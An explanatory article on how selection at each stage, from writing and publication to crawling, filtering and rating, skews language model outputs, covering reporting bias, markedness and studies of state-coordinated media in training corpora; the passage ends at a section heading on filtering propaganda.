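# How data curation and human selection shape biases in language model outputs

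## What bias means and the stages text passes through

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. The models learn from trillions of tokens of text, and their developers do not write the answers in advance. That text has been selected at several stages. People wrote down only some things, publishers and governments let only part of that through, and programs copied part of the web and discarded much of what they copied. Later, in many cases, paid raters preferred some of the model's answers to others. Research on bias in language models studies, among other things, how those choices affect what the models write.

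### How a language model learns

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model begins with random parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training program gives it a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable next time. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times in ten in the training text, these adjustments move the model towards giving "she" a probability of about 0.9, without anyone writing a rule about nurses.

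*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which releases its data and code along with its models. The largest was first trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. A shorter "mid-training" stage then used the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data were synthetic, meaning machine-generated.

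Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. For example, an explainer by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, says that a base model given the question "What is Mozilla?" may respond with "What is Firefox?", because a document may well contain a list of questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the recipe that Mozilla describes, workers first write example answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained version. The penalty is meant to prevent gibberish that scores highly,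 but Mozilla points out that it also helps preserve some of the toxic material the model picked up in pretraining.

Human raters are not always involved. The K2 Team built its flagship model by training separate specialist models in areas such as search and tool use, scoring the outcomes with automatic verifiers, and merging the specialists into one model. People still chose the tasks and the criteria for success.

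### Bias as a difference from a reference

The word "bias" came into English from the game of bowls, where it referred to the uneven weight that makes a ball curve. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) trace the word from bowls to statistics and then to computing. The statistician Ronald Fisher used it for the gap between an estimate and the true value, and in 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people. Only the 1996 sense implies blame. Of the 189 papers on AI bias that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 155 gave no working definition of the term.

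Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in its older, more neutral sense of deviation from a standard. Applied to language models, bias is a systematic difference between a model's outputs and a stated reference, which may be the facts, a population's views or a norm. "Systematic" means that the difference recurs when the question is repeated, unlike a random error. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes empirical references, which come from observed data, from ideal ones, which people set as targets. Most importantly in practice, Danks and London add that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

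Crime in the United States makes a good test. The polling firm Gallup regularly asks Americans whether there is more or less crime in the country than a year ago. Suppose someone asks a model this question a thousand times in November 2026 and gets "less" every time.

The answer looks unbiased when checked against the facts. USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026) uses FBI data to report that the violent crime rate fell 9.7% in 2025 and the property crime rate fell 12.8%. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (2026) found further declines in the first half of 2026 in a sample of 36 large cities.

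Measured against the public's views, the same answer is heavily biased. In Gallup's November 2026 poll, 46% of Americans said that crime had risen, as Asher (2026) reports in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*. The model never gave that answer. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) found that this share averaged 69% from 2005 to 2024, although crime rates fell nearly every year. A model that faithfully represented American opinion would therefore have been wrong about American crime for most of that period.

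When bias means departing from a norm, people can argue either way about whether an answer is biased. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two principles for language models that the federal government buys, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Answering only that there is "less" crime seems to satisfy the first, but that principle also requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, and Lopez and Graham note that victims report most kinds of violent crime to the police less than 70% of the time. (Their victim survey data, which include unreported crime, also show a long decline, so underreporting is a weaker objection than it sounds.) Neutrality is even harder to judge. In 2024, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats told Gallup that crime had risen; by November 2026 the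 figures were 35% and 45%. Anyone who judges neutrality by which party an answer suits would have called "less" a Democratic answer in 2024 and a Republican one two years later.

Some scholars think the word "bias" does not fit language models at all. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that every claim of bias is implicitly relative to some standard. A law can supply that standard for a hiring decision, but nothing supplies one, they say, when a model writes a story or an essay. They think it is better to ask what position the text comes from and who answers for it. This is a good objection to bare claims that a model "is biased", but it has less force against claims that specify a reference, such as the claim that a model is less likely than American adults to say that crime rose. Measurement cannot justify the choice of reference, though.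 *Justice After Identity* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately reproduces a common but harmful historical association. Such a model is unbiased relative to the written record, but whether it should match that record is a moral question.

### The chain from writer to reader

Text passes through seven stages. Someone writes it. A publisher, a platform or a government lets it appear and stay up. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, collects it. Filters keep it or drop it, and what they keep becomes the corpus, the text that a model trains on. The last three stages are training, the rating of the model's answers, and interpretation, when a user or a tester reads an answer and decides what it means.

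Different people shape the text at each stage, often without knowing of one another. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many people don't know their writing is in the corpora. Developers decide what counts as quality when they filter text. Annotators rank the answers, but the values they apply often come from a project manager or a client.

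A selection effect is a skew that arises because some texts were more likely than others to get through a stage. It can occur without dishonesty or censorship. If unhappy hotel guests post reviews more often than happy ones, the reviews will lean towards complaints even if every one is sincere.

The first four stages fix what is in the corpus, and a short formula describes their joint effect:

p_train(x) ∝ p(x) · w₁(x) · w₂(x) · w₃(x) · w₄(x)

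Here x is a kind of text, for instance text that expresses a particular view, and p(x) is how common that view is before anyone writes anything. Each w is a selection weight, the probability that text of kind x survives one stage:

- w₁ is the probability that someone who holds the view puts it in writing.
- w₂ is the probability that the writing gets published and stays available.
- w₃ is the probability that a crawler copies it.
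- w₄ is the probability that the filters keep it.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get each kind of text's actual share of the corpus, one multiplies along its row and divides by the total for all kinds. Only the ratios between kinds matter, so a filter that removes nine-tenths of every kind of text leaves the shares unchanged.

Real pipelines have this form, at least in the stages that developers control. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) break every selection method into a function that scores each text and a mechanism that uses the score. One method they describe scores a page by how likely it is to be a Wikipedia article and keeps it with that probability, so the score is a selection weight. Another keeps only pages that score above a threshold, such as 0.9, so the weight for a kind of text is the fraction of it that scores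 above the threshold. Developers usually run several methods in sequence. They may also repeat favoured documents, in which case w is an average number of copies and can exceed one.

To see how the weights build up, suppose people hold two views equally often and the four stages favour the first by 2 to 1, 1.5 to 1, 1.25 to 1 and 2 to 1.

| Stage | Ratio favouring the first view | Odds after the stage | First view's share |
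|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Writing | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Publication | 1.5 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Collection | 1.25 | 3.75 to 1 | 79% |
| Filtering | 2 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |

The product is 7.5 to 1, so the first view makes up about 88% of the corpus (7.5/8.5), even though no stage favoured it by more than 2 to 1. An auditor who inspected any one stage would find a modest preference and might reasonably let it pass.

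Percentages can make equal effects look unequal. Writing and filtering have the same ratio in the example, but writing moves the share by 17 points and filtering by only 9, because the share is already closer to 100% when filtering begins. Stages can also favour different views. If the filter had favoured the second view by 2 to 1 instead, the odds would have ended at 1.875 to 1 and the first view's share at 65%.

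Multiplying the weights works only if each weight describes the text that reaches its stage. Suppose that publishers reject informal writing and that a filter would also reject it. Published texts contain little informal writing, so the filter has little effect on them. Measuring the filter on unpublished text and using that figure in the multiplication would count the exclusion of informal writing twice.

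### Transmission, amplification and introduction

A stage transmits a skew when the skew comes out the same size as it went in, amplifies it when the skew comes out larger, and introduces one when there was no skew before. In the invented example, people held the two views equally often, so writing introduced the skew, and the next three stages amplified it. If a model trained on that corpus then gave the first view in 88% of its answers, the same share as in the corpus, training would have transmitted the skew; at 97%, training would have amplified it.

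Danks and London describe how a learning method with no bias of its own can pass on bias from its training data. A self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh picks up that city's driving habits, so it is biased relative to American driving as a whole, though it may not be biased relative to driving in Pittsburgh. They also describe how developers can introduce bias on purpose. For example, the developer of a system that will help allocate healthcare may decide that present patterns of care are unjust and train it on data that show the desired pattern instead. This makes the system biased relative to the statistics of present care in order to remove a bias relative to a moral norm.

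Telling the three apart requires measurements before and after a stage, because the same output can have different causes. An output that favours one view by 88 to 12 could come from a corpus with the same split, or from a balanced corpus and raters with a strong preference.

### How the inheritance claim became common

The usual short explanation is that models inherit the biases of their corpora. Friedman and Nissenbaum had already listed "preexisting" bias, which enters a system from society, alongside technical bias and bias that emerges in use. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), like many recent papers, cites Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) and Caliskan and colleagues (2017) for the finding that language systems encode stereotypes. Both of those studies examined word vectors, a forerunner of today's models. Danks and London (2017) treated training data as one of five sources of algorithmic bias.

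In *Biases in Large Language Models*, Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023) made the stronger claim that most types of bias originate in corpora and that models learn and amplify them. Among their evidence, they showed that Wikipedia in both English and Italian leans heavily towards sport, music and places. This skew in the input does not by itself show how the skew affects a model's output, and they said they knew of little work on how writers' demographics affect model behaviour. They also acknowledged that bias can enter later, through the data for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or the wording of a prompt.

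The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes inheritance part of the definition, describing biases as systematic deviations that "reflect disparities, stereotypes, or inaccuracies in the training data". Unless "training data" includes the raters' preferences, a skew that raters create during post-training would not count as a bias, and no experiment could then disprove the claim that models inherit their biases from training data.

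## What people write down and what they leave out

A corpus begins with people deciding that something is worth writing down. They don't write down most of what happens, and what they do write down is not a random sample. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In the formula for the make-up of a corpus, it is a difference in w₁, the weight for writing.

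The usual explanation for what people leave out comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation cooperate. One rule they follow, which he called the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already assume that a man has two legs, so people say "the man with one leg" but not "the man with two legs". Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, add that people also like to talk about what interests them, however rare it is.

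### How far text departs from the world

Researchers who built databases of general knowledge by extracting claims from text often assumed that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true or typical. Gordon and Van Durme tested this assumption using Google's counts of words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

In that text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the count for breathing to only 1.9 million. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time", and people mention someone's eyes about 390 times as often as someone's spleen. Races have at least as many losers as winners, but "won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race".

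For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme were able to compare the text with official US figures for 2006. Dividing the number of mentions by the number of crashes gives a rough estimate of the selection weights.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

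By this measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The figures in the last column mean little on their own, because the web also covers other years, other countries and fiction, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large ratio.

Rarity alone does not earn a mention. A scratch on the left bicep is unusual, but it is too trivial to report. People do mention brown hair, common as it is, because they care what other people look like. The skew also depends on the kind of text, since sports pages over-report matches and a tabloid over-reports celebrities. And some knowledge hardly ever appears in writing, such as the fact that solid objects keep their shape, because people learn it before they can read. (Publication bias, the tendency of scientific journals to favour some results over others, is a related skew that arises one stage later.)

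### From text counts to language models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated these comparisons on three models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The person is" and recorded the probability of each verb. For 20 actions, they compared these probabilities with Google's text counts and with real frequencies estimated from published statistics.

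For some everyday actions, the models were slightly closer to reality than the text counts were. Breathing makes up 24% of the real total for the 20 actions but only 0.35% of the total in text. BERT's estimate was 2.0% and RoBERTa's was 0.8%. The models exaggerated murder even more than text does. Its real share is less than two in a trillion and its share in text is 3.0%, while BERT's estimate was 5.2% and RoBERTa's was 7.9%. Across all 20 actions, each model was further from reality than the text counts were.

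Shwartz and Choi concluded that models amplify the bias in their training corpus. This goes slightly beyond their data, because the Google counts did not come from the text the models trained on. The results in their appendix are also mixed. Murder outweighs breathing by 8.5 to 1 in the text counts, but by only 4.6 to 1 in GPT-2 and 2.5 to 1 in BERT. Only RoBERTa widened this gap, to 9.7 to 1.

They found a similar mixture when they asked models what happens next. Given "The man turned on the faucet", the largest GPT-2 model produced "water gushed out of the sink" under one setting and a sentence about the man's blood spraying everywhere under another.

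Colour is a cleaner test because people agree about it. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They also counted colour words in Google's collection of digitised books, where "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". As Grice's maxim predicts, writers name a colour less often when the reader can guess it. A colour word accompanies 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. Picking the most frequent colour word gave the right answer for 44% of the single-colour objects, while the best of the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT models was right for 43%.

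A year later, much larger models had closed a good part of this gap. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, with five worked examples in each prompt. The largest versions got 82% and 81% of the single-colour objects right. Across all objects, PaLM's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, while its correlation with the text counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. If larger models were only better at memorising which words occur together, the correlation with the text counts should have risen too.

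### Whether a model can infer what nobody says

These results support an objection to the idea that reporting bias limits what a model can learn. Text contains plenty of indirect evidence about what people leave out, as Gordon and Van Durme themselves pointed out. "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day.

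A writer who avoids redundancy will seldom follow "Ann owns a dachshund" with "Ann owns a dog", because the first sentence entails the second, so the absence of the second is informative. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that one can recover which sentences entail which from a model's probabilities alone, if the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and the writers follow principles like Grice's. No real model meets the first condition, and real writers repeat themselves often enough to cast doubt on the second. But the proof shows that some of what people omit can in principle be recovered from text.

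The evidence from models is mixed. Shwartz and Choi tried to exploit sentences like the broken-glass example by adding "but surprisingly" statements to a test of cause and effect. Accuracy fell for four of the five models, often because they handled negation badly. The colour results are far better, although Liu and colleagues point out that they may not show inference. A longer passage somewhere in a huge corpus may well state an object's usual colour outright, and a large model could have memorised it.

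Writers have even less reason to state what is impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 base models gave to possible and impossible sentences. In the hardest pairs, the possible sentence described something odd ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") and the impossible one ended in a word that suited the topic ("by the brake"). Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in at least half of these pairs. In a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones did no better. The models did much better when the possible event was typical, so their probabilities seem to have depended on how typical the event was and how closely the words were related.

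Reporting bias explains at most part of that failure, since models could learn to prefer related words even from perfectly representative text. It is a likelier explanation for a related result. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models distinguish likely events from unlikely ones less well than possible events from impossible ones. If people over-report unlikely events, those events will look likelier in text than they are. Both studies tested models far weaker than those of late 2026, and Michaelov and colleagues deliberately measured raw probabilities, not answers to questions.

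A model can infer a fact correctly and still reproduce the skew of its training text when it writes. A base model learns to predict what people write. When someone asks it what colour most bananas are, the best prediction is "yellow". When it continues a story, "green banana" may still be likelier than "yellow banana", because it is more common in the stories people write. So a model can answer every common-knowledge question correctly and still overrepresent murders and plane crashes in its writing.

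### What captions omit

The objection is weakest where a skill depends on examples people rarely provide. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, mostly captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used Grice's maxims to predict four things captions would leave out: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after. A person who sees a cat to the left of a dog writes "a cat and a dog", since "left of" would suggest that the position mattered. Similarly, people don't write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat.

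Researchers searched LAION, a collection of two billion captioned web images, for keywords related to spatial relations and checked samples by hand. About 0.1% of the captions actually expressed a spatial relation, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

They then tested models from the OpenCLIP project, which were trained on LAION and score how well a caption fits an image. The models did little better than guessing on spatial relations and on before-and-after questions. They did worse than guessing on negation, getting about 12% right where chance would give 25%, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Across 32 combinations of model size, data size and length of training, more computation did not improve accuracy on spatial or temporal questions and improved it very little on negation. It did help with counting, which appears in the captions more often than the other three, but at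 that rate of improvement the models would need several orders of magnitude more computation to match people.

The paper's title goes further than this. The scaling tests covered only the OpenCLIP models, and some commercial models from 2024 did far better. OpenAI's o1, for instance, scored 98% on spatial relations and 97% on temporal questions, but only 65% on negation. These models' developers have not published the training data, so it is unclear whether scale or better data made the difference.

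Kamath and colleagues tested the cause more directly by recruiting people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. One group got the instructions from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, which don't ask for any of the four. Another group got instructions that asked for all four.

| Kind of information | Captions under COCO's instructions | Captions when asked for all four |
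|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8% | 14% |
| Counts | 23% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 52% |
| Before and after | 2% | 44% |

People could evidently supply the missing details but had seen no reason to. Asking for one kind of detail did not bring out the others, and neither did asking for longer captions. To test whether such data would help a model, the researchers fine-tuned one on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain was real but small, and the counting examples came from an existing dataset rather than newly written captions.

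### Markedness

The same habit affects how people describe each other. In one image dataset, one caption describes "a little girl in a pink dress" and another "an Asian girl in a pink dress". The girl in the first picture is white, but the writer did not say so. Linguists use the term markedness for this pattern, in which people name an attribute only when it departs from an assumed norm.

*Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) first looks for the pattern in 20 billion words of English-language online news, mostly from American sources. "Black" comes before "woman" about 16 times per 1,000 uses of the noun and "white" about 5 times, although the United States has several times as many white residents as Black ones. Rates also differ by gender, with "Asian" coming before "woman" nearly three times as often per use of the noun as before "man".

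They then built MARB, a dataset of 28,500 sentences from the web that contain "a person", "a woman" or "a man". They made copies of each sentence with a descriptor added, so that "I was talking to a woman" also appears as "I was talking to a trans woman" and "I was talking to a cis woman". The test measures how much less probable the descriptor makes the sentence. The descriptors cover race, queerness and disability. The experiments tested three older models on race and Mistral, Llama and Gemma on queerness, but did not test disability.

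Every descriptor made the sentences less probable, as one would expect when most sentences about people mention no such attribute. The drop was generally smaller for sentences about women than for those about men. In the three models tested on race, it was smaller for women with every racial descriptor, and the difference was largest for "Asian". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that being a woman is already a departure from the norm, which makes further labels more likely.

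The evidence for markedness is less consistent. "Asexual" was more expected than "allosexual" (someone who is not asexual), as the theory predicts, but "transgender" and "cisgender" were about equally expected. "White" and "black" were among the least surprising racial descriptors. The researchers attribute this to American debate, which often treats race as a matter of Black and white. Adding a word changes a sentence's length, which affects the score, so comparisons between descriptors are more reliable than any single score.

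A stereotype ties a group to a trait, as when a model assumes that a nurse is a woman, while markedness concerns whether a text names the group at all. A text can show markedness even if every sentence is true and flattering. Suppose a model writes a hundred stories about admirable doctors and mentions race only when the doctor is not white. The stories present white doctors as the default, but a test for stereotypes would not detect this. A test for markedness would, because it compares how often a text names a group to how common that group is.

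### Who writes

Grice's maxims apply to writers in general, but each writer assumes their own norm. Journalists in Nigeria, for example, would have little reason to label people as Black. Members of a group may also use a different word for themselves than outsiders do. The contents of a corpus therefore also depend on who writes it and how much each person writes.

The amount of text a group contributes per member is the fraction of members who write multiplied by the average output of those who do. The second factor can easily outweigh the first. Most Wikipedia readers never edit it, and a small minority of social media users write much of the text there. Suppose 1,000 people hold each of two opposing views. Ten people in the first group write 100 posts each, and 100 people in the second group write two each. The first view then accounts for 83% of the posts (1,000 of 1,200), even though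 the second has ten times as many authors. If three of the ten heavy posters stopped posting, that share would fall to 78% without anyone changing their mind.

Removing duplicates does not solve this. Gordon and Van Durme suggested counting only distinct references, so that a song lyric copied across the web counts once, but a prolific author's hundred differently worded posts would each still count.

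A wider range of writers fills some gaps but not all of them. Earlier work cited by Kamath and colleagues showed that people from different cultures describe different features of the same image, so new writers can add information that others omit. But when Kamath and colleagues tested a small OpenCLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages, it did worse than the English-only version on three of their four tests and slightly better on negation. Speakers of other languages also seem to leave out details such as whether the cat is to the left of the dog.

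## How publishers, journals and governments select text

Writing reaches a corpus only if someone publishes it and keeps it available, and w₂ is the probability of this in the formula for the make-up of a corpus. Publishers select partly for accuracy, since newspapers check facts and journals send papers to reviewers. But journals also favour new findings, book publishers favour what will sell, and social media platforms promote what holds attention. A government that controls the press favours text that supports it. As a result, an accurate study that found nothing new or an accurate report of an official's failures may never be published.

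Governments can lower w₂ for critical text by censoring it and raise w₂ for approved text by coordinating its publication. If forty newspapers print the same script, one text enters the record forty times, and w₂, read as an average number of copies, is well above one.

### State-coordinated text in a Chinese corpus

The most detailed evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, which combines six studies, the first five on China. The researchers started from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to central government scripts. The other holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

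The researchers searched for the same passages in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They counted a web document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from one text to the other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

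Of 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues searched for passages copied from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way, and 1.64% is about 12 times the share of documents they found. They also give a ratio of about 41, but this overstates the difference because it compares copied passages anywhere on the web with pages on Chinese Wikipedia's own site.

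Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked every known state outlet would keep most of the matching text. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. Most matches shared only some passages with the official text rather than reprinting it. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrasing across the Chinese web probably matters more than direct copying from state outlets.

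Russian news outlets also influence one another's choice of quotations. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference of quotation* estimates how often one outlet uses a quotation because another used it first. It puts the average impact of state-controlled media on other Russian outlets at 24.2%, about the same as the figure for the radio station Echo of Moscow.

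### What commercial models have memorised

Developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They picked about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They then gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and counted how often a model produced a near copy of the rest.

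The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Although official phrases may be formulaic, their endings should have been harder to guess than those of the ordinary phrases, because their openings had more varied continuations in CulturaX. The percentages do not measure how much state media the models trained on, because the researchers chose phrases that recur often.

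### Changing the training text

In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that anyone can download and train further, and whose original training data included little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 more documents each. One copy was trained on scripted news, and another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. For a third, they used ordinary Chinese web text from which they had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media. They then gave every copy the same short post-training, mostly in English.

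GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra documents made no difference, it should pick each side about half the time. It picked the retrained model's answer nearly 80% of the time after only 6,400 scripted articles.

That figure measures only how often the answers became more favourable. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after training on all 64,000 documents give some idea of the size of the change.

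| Extra training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Autocratic, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary Chinese web text | Autocratic, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | Not autocratic; a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | Not autocratic; a socialist form of democracy |

All three kinds of text made answers more favourable on average, but scripted news had the largest effect. The effect also appeared for questions in other languages, and was strongest in languages that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

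The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a commercial model. The scripted articles came near the end of Llama's training, and models tend to retain late material better. In a commercial corpus, such articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that ordinary post-training in a language can undo some of it.

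### Asking the same question in two languages

If state media shapes what models learn from Chinese text, commercial models should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the research, in which ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. When asked in English, it said that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on the definition of democracy.

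The fourth study tested this with 70 questions about China. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the Chinese and English versions of a question, both translated into the same language to hide which was which. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

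When an AI judge compared answers to a larger set of questions, it picked the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China 73% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. The figures for Anthropic's models were 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. The fifth study found the same pattern for China using questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

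The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to the models, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable than the answer in English. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, and the OpenAI models were sometimes less favourable in the national language.

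These audits date from 2023 to early 2025, so Waight and colleagues repeated several of the studies on current models for a companion website. Every model they tested still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. The newer models also completed the state phrases far more often than the older ones, as expected of larger models.

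### What else could explain the language gap

Only the Llama experiment provides causal evidence about training text, because it changed the text and measured the result. The fourth and fifth studies show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but they cannot show why. The sixth reports a correlation across countries that differ in many ways besides press freedom, including wealth and how much text they put online.

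People who write in Chinese may think better of the Chinese government than people who write in English. The Llama results give this some support, since even ordinary Chinese web text made the answers more favourable. But this cannot fully explain the results, because scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary text in the same language. Any such difference in opinion is also hard to separate from media control, which affects both what people in China believe and which of them can publish.

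Developers' rules could also shape a model's answers. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation policies together, and that outsiders can hardly separate their effects. If post-training makes a model more cautious about politics in one language than in another, its answers in the two languages will differ even if the corpus is not skewed.

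Waight and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, so it was not because models are more positive about everything in certain languages. The pattern also held with Spanish as the comparison language, and with Chinese for three of the four models, so it was not because English text is unusually harsh about unfree countries.

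The researchers acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone. Together they make a good case that state control of the media affects commercial models' answers, but they don't estimate how much of the gap between answers in the two languages it causes. The gap also doesn't measure accuracy. Where the English answer is wrong, a more favourable one could be closer to the facts.

### State media across 136 countries

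China has an unusually large web and unusually far-reaching censorship. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media beyond China, extracting 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a family of open corpora that also comes from Common Crawl. Their definition of state media includes both public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT.

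Controlled outlets supplied about 0.14% of English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. Their share of state media pages rose much more, from 39% to 93%, while state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the English web barely rose, while independent outlets almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharpest change, which began in late 2024, to publishers blocking web crawlers. Independent outlets' pages fell several-fold, and controlled outlets' pages fell far less. Blocking crawlers lowers w₃, the weight for collection, although the publisher makes the decision. State-owned outlets often keep their sites free to read because they depend less on subscriptions, and a government that wants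 an audience has little reason to block crawlers.

(These figures apply the 2025 classification of outlets to every year. That year, the classification moved the parent agency of Voice of America from independent to controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on this.)

State media supplies a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online. It accounts for 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. It also supplies 7.7% of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.8% in Māori, but all of those come from independent broadcasters, so a large share does not always mean propaganda. Li and colleagues count pages by website, so they miss official text that has spread to other sites, which made up most of the matches in the Chinese corpus.

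State media can also affect a model's answers without being in its training data. When Li and colleagues let models retrieve articles from a country's state media while answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreigners.

### Filtering propaganda out

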